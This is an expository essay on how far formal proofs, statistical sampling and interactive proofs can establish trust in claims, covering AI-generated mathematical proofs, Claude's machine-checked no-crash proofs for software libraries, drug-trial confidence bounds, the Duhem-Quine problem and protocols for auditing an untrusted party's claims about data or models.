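The August results have held up since then. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments and found no confirmed, unresolved error in any main result, though they had organised the assessments themselves and some reviewers had checked only parts of the arguments. A separate paper by Zhou, written with AI assistance, also refutes Connes's conjecture, but its counterexample is a single pair of groups, so it doesn't confirm OpenAI's infinite family.

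### Programs that provably do not crash

A theorem about software can match its description and still cover less than users want. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved each program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so testing could never cover them all. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

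Someone who uses one of these libraries in an app would probably like to know that the app is safe. The theorem is narrower in several ways:

- It covers the code that the test program runs. An app may call the library differently.
- It covers inputs under 64 MB, so a larger file could still cause a crash.
- It doesn't require correct output. An image decoder that turned every file into a blank picture would satisfy it.
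- It concerns programs compiled for RISC-V processors with musl, a small version of the standard C library. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc, a larger one.
- It describes a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux. If a real chip behaves differently from the model, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to its published standard, according to OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology site. That result covers correct behaviour, but the standard is written in English, so the proof relies on someone having translated it faithfully into formal terms.

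It is difficult to move such proofs to common hardware. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) compares two versions of a routine that checks whether two strings are equal. The musl version for RISC-V has 14 instructions, while the glibc version for the x86 processor he used has 316. His own theorem covers a complete run of an x86 program, but it assumes one specific processor, an operating system that never refuses certain memory requests, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash during start-up, before its main part begins.

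Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the proved property instead. He points out that even the best-known verified systems, the compiler CompCert and the operating-system kernel seL4, have had bugs.

Engineers can test a model by running it and the real program on the same inputs and comparing the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend this, but note that it catches only some errors. The test is worth running because AI-written models can be badly wrong. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which models of real systems scored near 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code. When the researchers asked Claude to model one database's code, it returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but bore little resemblance to the database's code.

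### Hume on demonstration

David Hume had a more general doubt. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), book 1, part 4, section 1, he argued that even a correct demonstration gives the person who follows it only a probability. His argument has five steps:

1. The rules of a demonstrative science, such as arithmetic, are certain.
2. People who apply the rules sometimes make mistakes.
3. After finishing a demonstration, then, a person has to judge how likely it is that they made one, given their past record.
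4. That judgement comes from experience, so it is only probable.
5. Their confidence in the conclusion is therefore only probable too.

Hume observed that no mathematician fully trusts a new proof. Confidence grows as the author rereads it, then as friends approve, and is greatest when scholars generally accept it. He also considered splitting a long sum into additions of two single numbers. He argued that if each small addition were certain, the total would be too. Since nobody is certain of a long sum, he concluded that even the smallest addition is only probable. This is plausible if "certain" means beyond all doubt, because an error rate of one in a million would be impossible to notice in one addition but would probably show up over several million.

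Hume then argued that the judgement in step 3 might also be wrong, so it needs a second judgement about its reliability, then a third, and so on. He thought each new doubt would reduce the remaining confidence until none was left. Since people go on believing things anyway, he concluded that belief depends more on feeling than on reasoning.

One of several replies philosophers give to this regress is that endless reductions in confidence need not add up to a total loss. If the first doubt removes 1% of the confidence, the next 0.01%, and each later one a hundredth as much as the one before, about 98.99% remains.

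An uncertain error rate may be higher or lower than estimated. Suppose someone thinks they get one proof in 100 wrong, but admits that the true figure is equally likely to be zero or two in 100. They should still be 99% confident in their next proof.

Thomas Reid objected in 1785 that Hume used reason to show that reason has no force, like a man who claims to see clearly that everyone is blind. Hume had anticipated this objection and answered that the sceptic can borrow reason's own standards, and that reason and the sceptical argument then weaken each other.

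The first two replies seem enough to stop the regress, but they don't affect the five steps. Those steps concern the reader's confidence, and the theorem is no less true because the reader might have misread the proof. A proof kernel makes far fewer mistakes than a person, but people know this from its record, which includes the false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted in July.

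### Proofs as a social process

In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis used Hume's remark about friends and the learned world as the basis for an attack on program verification. They argued, in Kallel and El Louadi's summary, that people come to trust a theorem because many of them read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. In their view, formal verifications of programs are too long and dull for anyone to do this, so the verifications cannot earn the same trust. In 1988, James Fetzer added that a proof can only relate formal objects to one another, so it cannot show that a running computer, which is a physical object, behaves as its formal description requires.

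Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, revives part of this criticism in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He wrote it in response to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical articles on a single day in October, many with Lean code. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority", because he doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. He describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, and regards Lean as a mechanised sceptic that cannot replace a human one.

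Independent checkers answer much of the 1979 argument. If several programs by different people have checked the long, dull part of a proof, nobody needs to read it, and readers can concentrate on the statement. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends this division of work for overseeing AI in general. Mathematicians have also begun to use the August results in their own work. Sienicki and Sienicki list two papers that build new groups from one of OpenAI's constructions, and another that strengthens its theorem about lattices, all within weeks. OpenAI had published manuscripts of those results for people to read, but the Riemann proof from November has no conventional paper, so others will find it harder to build on its ideas.

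Checkers give no answer to Fetzer, since running a second kernel reveals nothing about how a processor behaves. Engineers have to test the processor.

Friedman's objection is partly right. Someone who accepts a theorem because Anthropic or OpenAI says Lean verified it is relying on authority. Downloading the proof and running two checkers gives better evidence than a company's word, because anyone can inspect the checkers, but it still doesn't explain why the theorem is true. However, mathematicians have always cited theorems whose proofs they haven't read, so Friedman's standard would also exclude much of what they count as knowledge.

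Human review also has limits. An early review of OpenAI's results reported an apparent error in a formula about quantum games. The reviewers had used text extracted from a PDF, and the extraction had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned a probability of failure into a probability of success. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

There are also few reviewers. Kallel and El Louadi give the maximum number of audits as H/a, where H is the hours qualified experts have available and a is the hours one audit takes. For example, twenty specialists who can each spare ten hours a month could complete five forty-hour audits a month, however many proofs AI systems produce.

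### The empirical leaves of a formal proof

Suppose someone relies on one of the October proofs for the claim that a library won't crash on their phone. The tree looks roughly like this, with AND as the aggregation rule:

- The library will not crash on this phone.
  - The theorem follows from the axioms.
  - The checker has no relevant bug and ran on working hardware.
  - The formal property "no crash" means what the phone's owner means by it.
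  - The phone's processor and operating system behave as the model describes.
  - The phone uses the library only in ways, and on file sizes, that the theorem covers.

Only the first subclaim is formal. It contains nearly all the steps, and the checker tests every one exactly. The other four depend on observation or judgement, and any of them can fail while the theorem remains true. The fourth does fail for nearly every phone, because phones use ARM processors and the model describes RISC-V.

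A theorem in pure mathematics doesn't depend on a processor model or on the size of users' files, so only the second and third of these subclaims remain alongside the formal one. The number of these extra subclaims doesn't grow with the length of the proof. The 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the five-line proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" both need a sound checker and a faithful statement. A rare bug in the checker is more likely to matter in a longer proof, but running another checker takes minutes or hours of computer time.

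The statement of a machine-checked theorem is harder to recheck if it uses many unfamiliar definitions, because a second expert may misunderstand them in the same way as the first. In proofs about software, the weakest assumption is usually the model of the processor. Engineers can compare the model with real chips on millions of inputs, but they will always leave most inputs untested.

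## Empirical claims and confidence bounds

Engineers who test a processor on some inputs have the same problem as doctors who test a drug on some patients. Both want to know about cases they haven't observed, and they can only treat the observed cases as a sample.

### A drug trial as a tree

The claim "this drug lowers blood pressure" is too vague to check. A more precise claim is that twelve weeks on the drug lowers systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) by an average of 5 mmHg more than twelve weeks on a placebo, among adults with hypertension in one country. No trial could confirm a figure of exactly 5, so the claim also needs a range, such as 3 to 7 mmHg.

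Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial put 400 patients on the drug and 400 on a placebo. Average pressure fell by 13 mmHg in the drug group and by 8 in the placebo group. (People tend to enrol when their pressure is unusually high, so some fall is likely even without treatment.) The claim then splits into four branches:

| Branch | Leaf | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | The cuffs agree with a reference gauge | sample |
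| Measurement | Nobody who took readings could tell who had the drug | judgement |
| Measurement | Every entry in the data file matches the clinics' records | calculation |
| Randomisation | The allocation program, rerun from its recorded seed, gives the same list | calculation |
| Randomisation | Staff could not see the next assignment before enrolling a patient | judgement |
| Analysis | The average falls were 13 and 8, with a margin of error of 1.9 on the difference | calculation |
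| Analysis | The difference among these 800 patients is close to the difference among all patients like them | sample |
| Analysis | The researchers ran the analysis they had planned | judgement |
| Analysis | The patients who dropped out would not have changed the result | judgement |
| Transfer | The trial patients match the country's patients in age, sex and kidney function | sample |
| Transfer | They do not differ in anything else that alters the drug's effect | judgement |

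The three calculations are as checkable as a formal proof, since anyone with the files can repeat them and get the same answer. In general, the overall claim holds only if every check passes, although a small failure, such as a few patients dropping out, may only shift the estimate a little.

Randomisation makes the two groups differ only by chance, even in features that nobody measured, so the margin of error covers those differences too. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 14 mmHg in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(14²/400 + 14²/400) = 0.99 mmHg. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin of 1.9 mmHg, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 6.9 mmHg.

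*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) points out that such assumptions are easy to write down but hard to satisfy, because they depend on a long series of actions going right, from finding patients and obtaining consent to following everyone up.

### Why more splitting does not help

A doubtful step in a proof can be split until every piece passes an exact check. Suppose we similarly split the sampled difference of 5 mmHg into results from eight clinics, each with 50 patients per group. Each clinic's result has a margin of about 5.5 mmHg, and averaging the eight gives a margin of 1.9 mmHg, the same as before the split. Comparing patients within each clinic can remove any variation between clinics, but patients within a clinic still vary.

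Splitting the claim down to single patients is worse, because nobody can check a claim like "the drug lowered this patient's pressure by 12 mmHg." The patient's readings of 151 before treatment and 139 after may both be accurate, but nobody can observe the same patient over the same twelve weeks without the drug. The trial can estimate an average effect because the placebo group stands in for those missing observations.

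The remaining uncertainty is about people outside the trial, and rearranging the 800 results adds no information about them. Reducing it requires more patients, and halving the margin of error requires a trial four times as large.

### How many samples are enough

The calculation is simplest for a proportion. Suppose a checker wants to know what proportion p of the country's treated patients have a reading below 140 after twelve weeks. The checker draws n patients independently and at random, and finds a proportion p̂ in the sample. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the chance of p̂ missing p by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The argument takes five steps:

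1. Let S be the number of sampled patients below 140, so S averages np. For any positive s, S exceeds np by at least nε exactly when e^(s(S−np)) is at least e^(snε). By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level. The chance of overshooting is therefore at most the average of e^(s(S−np)), divided by e^(snε).
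2. Because the draws are independent, the average of e^(s(S−np)) is a product of n equal factors, one per patient.
3. Each factor is at most e^(s²/8). As a function of s, its logarithm starts at 0 with slope 0, and its second derivative is the variance of a quantity between 0 and 1, which cannot exceed 1/4.
4. The chance of overshooting is therefore at most e^(ns²/8 − snε). Choosing s = 4ε makes this as small as possible, namely e^(−2nε²).
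5. The same argument covers undershooting, so doubling the bound covers both.

A sample of n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) patients is enough to keep the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε at or below δ. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05, and the formula gives ln(40)/0.005, or about 737.8, so 738 patients are enough.

| Margin | Confidence | Samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
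| 0.05 | 95% | 738 |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 1,521 |
| 0.025 | 95% | 2,952 |
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |

Greater precision increases the required sample much more than greater confidence does. Cutting the chance of a miss from one in 20 to one in 1,000 roughly doubles the sample, while cutting the margin of error to a fifth multiplies it by 25. The required sample doesn't depend on the size of the country. These sample sizes are for a checker who works alone, and help from an untrusted party can sometimes reduce them. If a case has several sampled leaves, the checker must also divide the total δ among them.

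Hoeffding's bound holds for every sample size and every p, but it requires more patients than the usual bell-curve approximation, which needs only 385 for the first row. The gap is wider for averages. If changes in pressure can span 100 mmHg, Hoeffding's bound requires 4,612 patients to estimate one group's average change to within 2 mmHg, because it uses only the range. With a standard deviation of 14 mmHg, the bell-curve calculation needs 189.

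### Bounds on a failure nobody has seen

Suppose none of the 400 patients on a drug had a serious side effect. The observed rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n patients is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

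If none of 400 patients has the side effect, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 0.75%. At that rate, a million people taking the drug would have 7,500 cases. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the researchers would need about 30,000 patients with no cases. One case among n patients raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. The same arithmetic limits claims that an AI system almost never fails.

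The rule of three is much tighter than Hoeffding's bound here. With no cases in 400, a one-sided Hoeffding bound only limits the rate to about 6%, because it doesn't account for how little variation a rate near zero produces.

### What 95% confidence means

If researchers computed 95% confidence intervals in very many studies, and all the assumptions held every time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean that the interval from 3.1 to 6.9 has a 95% chance of containing the true effect, which is either in that interval or not. Greenland and colleagues list this misreading among 25 common misinterpretations. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that a high proportion of the people tested still overstate the certainty that intervals provide, although they make fewer mistakes with intervals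 than with significance tests.

The interval also doesn't predict where the next trial's estimate will fall. Greenland and colleagues calculate that, even when everything goes right, a second trial of the same size has only an 83% chance of producing an estimate inside the first trial's 95% interval, because both estimates vary.

Counting successful trials is a poor way to combine their results. If five trials of a drug each give P = 0.10, a result at least as extreme as each one would occur one time in ten if the drug did nothing. All five miss the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the majority vote used earlier as a first model, which records only whether each trial met the cut-off, would count them all against the drug. Yet combining the five P values by a standard formula gives 0.01, which is fairly strong evidence that the drug works.

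The main assumption behind Hoeffding's bound and the rule of three is that the draws are independent and come from the population of interest. Suppose the checker, for convenience, takes 740 patients from ten clinics, 74 from each. Patients at the same clinic share doctors and neighbourhoods, so their results resemble each other. With a correlation of only 0.05 within clinics, the 740 patients provide about as much information on the proportion as 159 independent ones.

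A Bayesian posterior does give a probability that the effect lies in a certain range, but it requires a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each size of effect was before the trial. Suppose earlier drugs of the same type lowered pressure by 2 mmHg on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and we use that as the prior. Weighting the prior and the trial by their precision (one over the variance) gives a posterior average of 4.4 mmHg and a 95% range from 2.7 to 6.1. If the prior instead treats every size of effect as equally plausible, the range is again 3.1 to 6.9, but it now has a 95% probability of containing the effect, given that prior.

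The choice of prior matters most when data are thin. In the example of the 400 patients without a side effect, someone who started with all rates from 0 to 1 equally plausible would get almost the same upper bound as the rule of three. But someone who had thought it 50% likely that the drug could not cause the side effect at all, and spread the other 50% evenly over all rates, would now be 99.75% sure that it can't. Because the same data can lead to such different conclusions, anyone who reports a posterior should also report the prior.

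### Errors that more data will not reveal

The judgements in the table fall outside every bound so far, and so does a sample from the wrong source.

The international standard for automatic blood pressure cuffs accepts a device with an average error of up to 5 mmHg, as large as the effect in the claim. This error need not bias the result, because an error that is the same in both groups cancels when we subtract one from the other. An error in only one group doesn't cancel. If nurses guess who is on the drug and unintentionally record those patients 3 mmHg too low, a trial of a drug whose true effect is 2 mmHg will tend to find 5. A larger trial would make people more confident of the wrong answer, because with 40,000 patients in each group the interval would shrink to between 4.8 and 5.2.

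Applying a trial's result to a different population can add similar uncertainty. Suppose the trial excluded people with kidney disease, who make up 30% of the country's patients. If the effect is 5 mmHg in the other patients, and we are sure only that it lies between −5 and 10 mmHg in those with kidney disease, then the average for the whole country lies between 2 and 6.5 mmHg. That range follows by arithmetic, but it depends on a judgement about the limits for kidney patients, which a larger trial that excluded the same people would not test.

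Selective analysis is harder to spot because every reported calculation may be correct. If researchers test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, each at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. Reporting only that one makes its P value meaningless. Greenland and colleagues note that selection can also favor null results, when a study's sponsor would prefer to find no effect. Registering the analysis plan in advance helps a lot because a checker can compare the published analysis with the plan, but it can't rule out that the researchers looked at the data before registering.

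### Which assumption to blame

If a second trial of the drug finds no difference, the drug may not work, or the patients may not have taken their tablets, the cuffs may have been faulty, or the pharmacy may have mixed up the boxes. A proof kernel identifies the bad step when it rejects a proof, but a failed trial shows only that at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

The Duhem-Quine thesis is that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself, because it yields a prediction only together with auxiliary assumptions, such as those about instruments and conditions. If a hypothesis H and assumptions A₁ to A_k together imply a result, and the result fails to appear, it follows only that at least one of the k + 1 statements is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge.

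The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two cases in which astronomers had to choose between rejecting a theory and rejecting an assumption used with it. When Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they again kept the theory and proposed another planet, Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

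This is a serious objection to treating leaves as isolated checks. Even "this patient read 139" relies on a theory of how blood pressure cuffs work, as does every other reading in the tree. An auxiliary assumption that nobody thought of doesn't appear in the tree.

One reply is to test the auxiliaries separately. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, uses the example of the 1919 eclipse expeditions, which measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. One set of results disagreed with Einstein's prediction. Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror, but supporters of Newton were suspicious because he believed Einstein. The deciding evidence was a detailed analysis of the data, which implicated the mirror and didn't depend on anyone's opinion of Einstein. In the drug trial, a blood test can show whether patients took their tablets, even if the drug doesn't lower blood pressure. *Corroboration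 and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) similarly argues that scientists can measure how well auxiliary assumptions have stood up to tests, and use this to decide what to do next.

A Bayesian reply is to calculate how much a failed prediction should count against each claim behind it. Mayo describes an example by Jon Dorling, in which the moon's motion disagreed with a prediction based on Newton's theory and the assumption that tidal friction was negligible. Dorling gave the theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6, and treated the two as independent. The observed motion is impossible if both are true, has some tiny probability c if only the assumption is true, and has probability 50c if the assumption is false, whether or not the theory is true.

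| Newton's theory | Tides negligible | Prior | Chance of the observed motion | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| true | true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.36 | 50c | 18c |
| false | true | 0.06 | c | 0.06c |
| false | false | 0.04 | 50c | 2c |

The products add up to 20.06c. The theory keeps a probability of 18/20.06, or 0.897, and the probability of the assumption about tides drops to 0.06/20.06, or 0.003.

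Mayo objects that this reconstructs a decision without justifying it. If we swap the numbers for the theory and the assumption, we end up blaming Newton's theory instead, and we can't use Bayes's theorem to determine which set of numbers is right. She also thinks 0.003 is far too low a probability for the assumption about tides. Weak evidence for an assumption is a reason not to blame the theory yet, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is false.

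Her criticism is fair if the numbers are only someone's opinions. But the calculation also shows why separate tests matter so much. Suppose that before the failed second trial's result, we were 90% sure that the drug works and 60% sure that the patients took their tablets. For simplicity, assume a null result is impossible if both are true and equally likely in the other three cases. The null result then lowers the probability that the drug works only to 78%. If blood tests had first made us 99% sure that the patients took their tablets, the same result would lower it to 8%.

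Larry Laudan, another critic of the thesis, argued that its defenders often confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable. One can always save a hypothesis by calling the data a hallucination, but that doesn't make this as good a response as any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this too quick an answer to Quine, who held that the standards of good reasoning are themselves open to revision. That objection may be right about knowledge in general, but in a drug trial both sides usually accept the same blood test, which is enough to settle whether patients took their tablets.

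### Where checking stops

The blood test depends on a working laboratory, and the laboratory must be checked too. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *The Regress Problem*, trace this difficulty to the ancient sceptics, especially Agrippa, who probably lived in the first century AD. Anyone who keeps being asked "how do you know?" has three options: give reasons forever, stop at an unsupported reason, or argue in a circle. The sceptics rejected all three and concluded that we should suspend judgement.

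Later philosophers have defended each option. Foundationalists, following Aristotle, hold that some beliefs need no support from others. Coherentists hold that we justify a whole system of beliefs that fit together, which is less crude than arguing in a circle. Infinitists accept the endless chain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, their view attracted serious interest only in the early twenty-first century.

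An endless chain of reasons may still support a claim if each reason gives only probable support. *Fading Foundations and the Emergence of Justification* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) describes how the influence of the last reason shrinks as the chain gets longer. Suppose each claim has a 99% chance of being true if the reason for it is true, and a 4% chance if that reason is false. In a chain of three claims, raising the probability of the last from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the probability of the first from 0.17 to 0.89. In a chain of 100, the same change raises it only from 0.796 to 0.801.

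This result depends on that 4%. If a claim were certain to be false whenever its reason was false, the last reason would still matter a lot, because it could move the probability of the first claim in the chain of 100 from 0.04 to 0.33. The 99% and 4% figures also need support, presumably from observation. So fading foundations make the first claim depend less on the last reason, but they don't explain why we may trust observation at all.

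In *The Structure of Justification*, Hasan asks whether each theory makes justification too easy or too hard to get. It would be too easy to justify trusting a trial's blood-pressure cuffs if the manufacturer's recommendation were enough, and too hard if that required an endless series of calibrations. In practice, technicians compare the cuff with a workshop gauge, and the gauge with a national laboratory's instrument. The series ends at the definition of the unit, which needs no evidence because it is a convention. The claim that the laboratory's instrument matches that definition does need evidence.

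A formal proof also depends on unproved axioms. This is acceptable because the proof only has to show that the theorem follows from them. A trial report could be conditional in the same way ("if the gauge was accurate, the drug works"), but a doctor treating a patient still has to decide whether the gauge was accurate.

The best reason to stop checking seems to be that further checks could not change the answer enough to matter. If the workshop gauge is accurate to 0.1 mmHg, it adds at most that much to a margin of 1.9, and money for more calibration would be better spent on more patients. Evidence that the gauge was faulty would justify reopening the question. The mere possibility of a fault is a weaker reason, because any instrument used to check the gauge might be faulty too.

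## Checking what another party learned from data

A drug company may hold records of millions of prescriptions, while a regulator can collect only a few thousand. The regulator can ask the company what its records show, but the company has a stake in the answer. How much can an untrusted party's help reduce the number of samples a checker needs?

Interacting with the party that makes a claim about a single proportion generally can't reduce the number of fresh samples needed to check it. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, study an auditor who checks a company's claim about how often its AI model gives acceptable answers. Unless the rate is close to 0 or 1, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² fresh samples to detect an error of size g in the claimed rate, however long the exchange with the company.

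The company can save the auditor most of the scoring, though. The auditor sends it the sampled cases, and the company returns a score for each. The auditor checks that the scores average to the claimed rate and rescores a random subset. If the company has shifted the average by two percentage points, at least 2% of its pass-or-fail scores are false. By the rule of three, rescoring about 150 cases will reveal at least one false score with 95% probability. This helps a lot when an expert has to score each case by hand.

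Honest scorers also disagree. Suppose the two sides' scores can differ completely on 1% of cases and by up to 0.5 percentage points on the rest, for an average difference of up to about 1.5 points. Couteau and colleagues require the gap to exceed twice that, so the auditor could only catch errors larger than about three points.

### Claims about many outcomes at once

An untrusted prover can reduce the number of samples a verifier needs when the claim concerns many probabilities together. Suppose a retailer lists a million products, and each sale is a draw from a distribution over them. A claim might concern how many products sell at all (the support size), how unpredictable the next sale is (the entropy), or how far sales are from being spread evenly. The usual measure of this distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the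 same set of outcomes.

Estimating any of these three quantities from samples alone takes on the order of N/log N samples, where N is the number of possible outcomes. Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, proved that a verifier can check a claimed value with about √N samples if it can exchange two messages with a prover who knows the distribution. For a million products, ignoring logarithmic factors, checking takes roughly a thousand samples, while estimating takes roughly a million.

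Most of the information in a small sample comes from repeats. Among 4,000 sales drawn evenly from a million products, we expect about 8 pairs of sales of the same product. If only half a million products sell, we expect about 16. (With 1,000 sales, the figures are 0.5 and 1, too close to tell apart, so "roughly a thousand" also leaves out a constant.) A verifier can distinguish these two cases without help. But many mixtures of popular and rare products produce the same number of repeats, so repeats alone don't reveal how many products sell. A prover helps by stating the mixture, so the verifier has one specific claim to test.

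Chiesa and Gur (2017) began the study of proofs about a distribution that a verifier checks using samples, in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*. In the simplest version, the prover writes out the whole distribution, and the verifier tests whether the list is accurate using about √N samples, where N is the number of possible outcomes. This works for any property of the distribution, but the list needs an entry for nearly every outcome.

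A longer proof doesn't always reduce the number of samples a verifier needs. To tell whether a distribution is exactly uniform or far from uniform, a verifier needs about √N samples whatever the prover writes down, and that many are enough without a prover. Proofs about a fixed file take much less work to check. For example, a reader can check an alleged copy of the file by comparing a few random lines with the original. The verifier can't look up a product's probability this way and has to wait for the product to appear in the sample.

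### How a secret catches a lying prover

One of Chiesa and Gur's protocols needs far fewer than √N samples. The outcomes are numbers from 1 to N, and the prover claims that no two neighbouring numbers both occur. The verifier does the following for each sample:

1. Draw a number x from the distribution.
2. Toss a coin in secret. Send x if it lands heads and x + 1 if it lands tails.
3. Ask the prover what x was, and reject the claim if the answer is wrong.

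Suppose the verifier sends 8. The original was either 7 or 8, and if the claim is true, only one of these ever occurs. The prover knows which one and always answers correctly. If 7 and 8 occur equally often, the prover has to guess and is wrong half the time. More computing power doesn't help, because the message contains no information about how the coin landed.

Suppose 10% of draws fall in separate pairs of equally common neighbours. Half the messages from those draws are ambiguous and the prover has to guess, so it gets 2.5% of all answers wrong on average. The verifier can then catch the lie with 95% probability using 119 samples, whatever the size of N. Without a prover, the verifier would have to draw both members of a pair, which takes on the order of √N samples.

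Herman (2024) explains in *Public Coin Interactive Proofs for Label-Invariant Distribution Properties* that Herman and Rothblum's protocol also depends on a secret. The verifier sends the prover a list in which each entry is equally likely to be a draw from the distribution or an outcome picked uniformly at random from all N, without revealing which. As a simplified example, suppose there are a million products, and one product's true share of sales is three in a million. Three quarters of its appearances on such lists come from real sales. A prover who claims its share is one in a million implies that only half do. The verifier knows which entries came from real sales, so it can compare the implied fraction with the actual one over all the products for which the prover claimed the same share.

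Only the verifier needs fewer samples, since an honest prover still needs about N to learn the distribution. Herman and Rothblum later extended the approach to a much wider class of properties, with a prover who also learns about the distribution only by sampling.

### Public coins and private records

In a public-coin protocol, the verifier reveals each coin toss immediately and draws samples only after the conversation ends. This rules out the trick with neighbouring numbers, because a prover who saw the tosses could undo every shift. Public coins are still attractive because a standard cryptographic method can often turn such a protocol into a written proof that needs no conversation.

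Chiesa and Gur proved a limit on what public coins can achieve. The number of samples multiplied by the length of the messages must be at least on the order of the number of samples needed without a prover. Herman's public-coin protocol covers the same kinds of claim as the secret-coin one and uses about N^(2/3) samples. For N of one million, again leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the costs compare as follows:

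| Method | Samples | Length of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No prover | 1,000,000 | none |
| Prover writes out the distribution | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Two messages, secret coins | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two messages, public coins | 10,000 | 10,000 |

In the public-coin protocol, the verifier picks outcomes uniformly at random from all N and asks the prover for the probability of each. It groups outcomes with similar stated probabilities, draws fresh samples, and checks that each group turns up as often as those probabilities imply. A prover could pass that check by overstating some probabilities and understating others, so the verifier also counts how often the same outcome appears in two separate samples, which depends on the squares of the probabilities. If the prover reports two outcomes as 2 in a million each when they are really 1 and 3 in a million, the sum is still 4, but the squares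 of the true values add up to 10 instead of 8. Nobody knows whether a public-coin protocol can do better than N^(2/3).

Secret-coin protocols can also reveal sensitive samples to the prover. A hospital that checks a claim this way, for example, sends the prover entries from its patients' records. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, require that adding or removing one person's record change the probability of any exchange by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ.

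They found that strict privacy removes the advantage of secret coins. If ε is at most on the order of 1/√s for s samples (about 0.01 for 10,000 samples) and δ is small enough, any protocol with one message each way has a public-coin equivalent that needs essentially the same resources. A message that hardly depends on any one record also hardly depends on which samples the verifier drew, so a prover who knows the distribution can work out a message the verifier might well have sent. Secret coins do help when ε is on the order of log s, but that gives very little privacy, because with 10,000 samples, changing one record could change a message's probability by a factor of thousands.

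Du and colleagues also made Herman's protocol private, using about (N/ε)^(2/3) samples. With a million outcomes and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 46,000 samples instead of 10,000. Some claims need only a very short proof. To show that six traits with ten values each are independent in a population, the prover sends 60 numbers, the frequency of each value of each trait. If the traits are independent, these numbers determine the frequencies of all million combinations. The verifier tests that prediction with about √N samples, plus extra samples for privacy.

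### Is this model close to the best?

In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues apply the idea to buying a trained model. The seller claims that its model is nearly as good as any in some class of models. A model's loss is the share of cases it gets wrong. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, the buyer should accept a model only if its loss is within ε of the lowest in the class, and the probability of a mistake should be at most δ.

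Checking is easy if the buyer knows that some model in the class is perfect. The buyer tests the seller's model on fresh cases, and Hoeffding's bound gives a sample size that doesn't depend on the class. Learning a good model, however, takes more data as the class gets richer. The standard measure of richness is the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way.

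Without a perfect model, the buyer can measure that the seller's model is wrong 16% of the time, but doesn't know whether another model in the class would do much better. The seller can sometimes prove that none would. Take the class of rules that call a patient ill if a blood reading is above some cutoff. Suppose 15% of all patients are ill with readings below 40, and another 15% are healthy with readings above 60. A cutoff of 40 or more gets the whole first group wrong, and a lower cutoff gets the whole second group wrong. Every rule in the class is therefore wrong for at least 15% of patients, so a rule that is wrong for 16% is within one percentage point of the best. To verify this, the buyer only has to check the model's error rate and the share of patients in each of the two groups.

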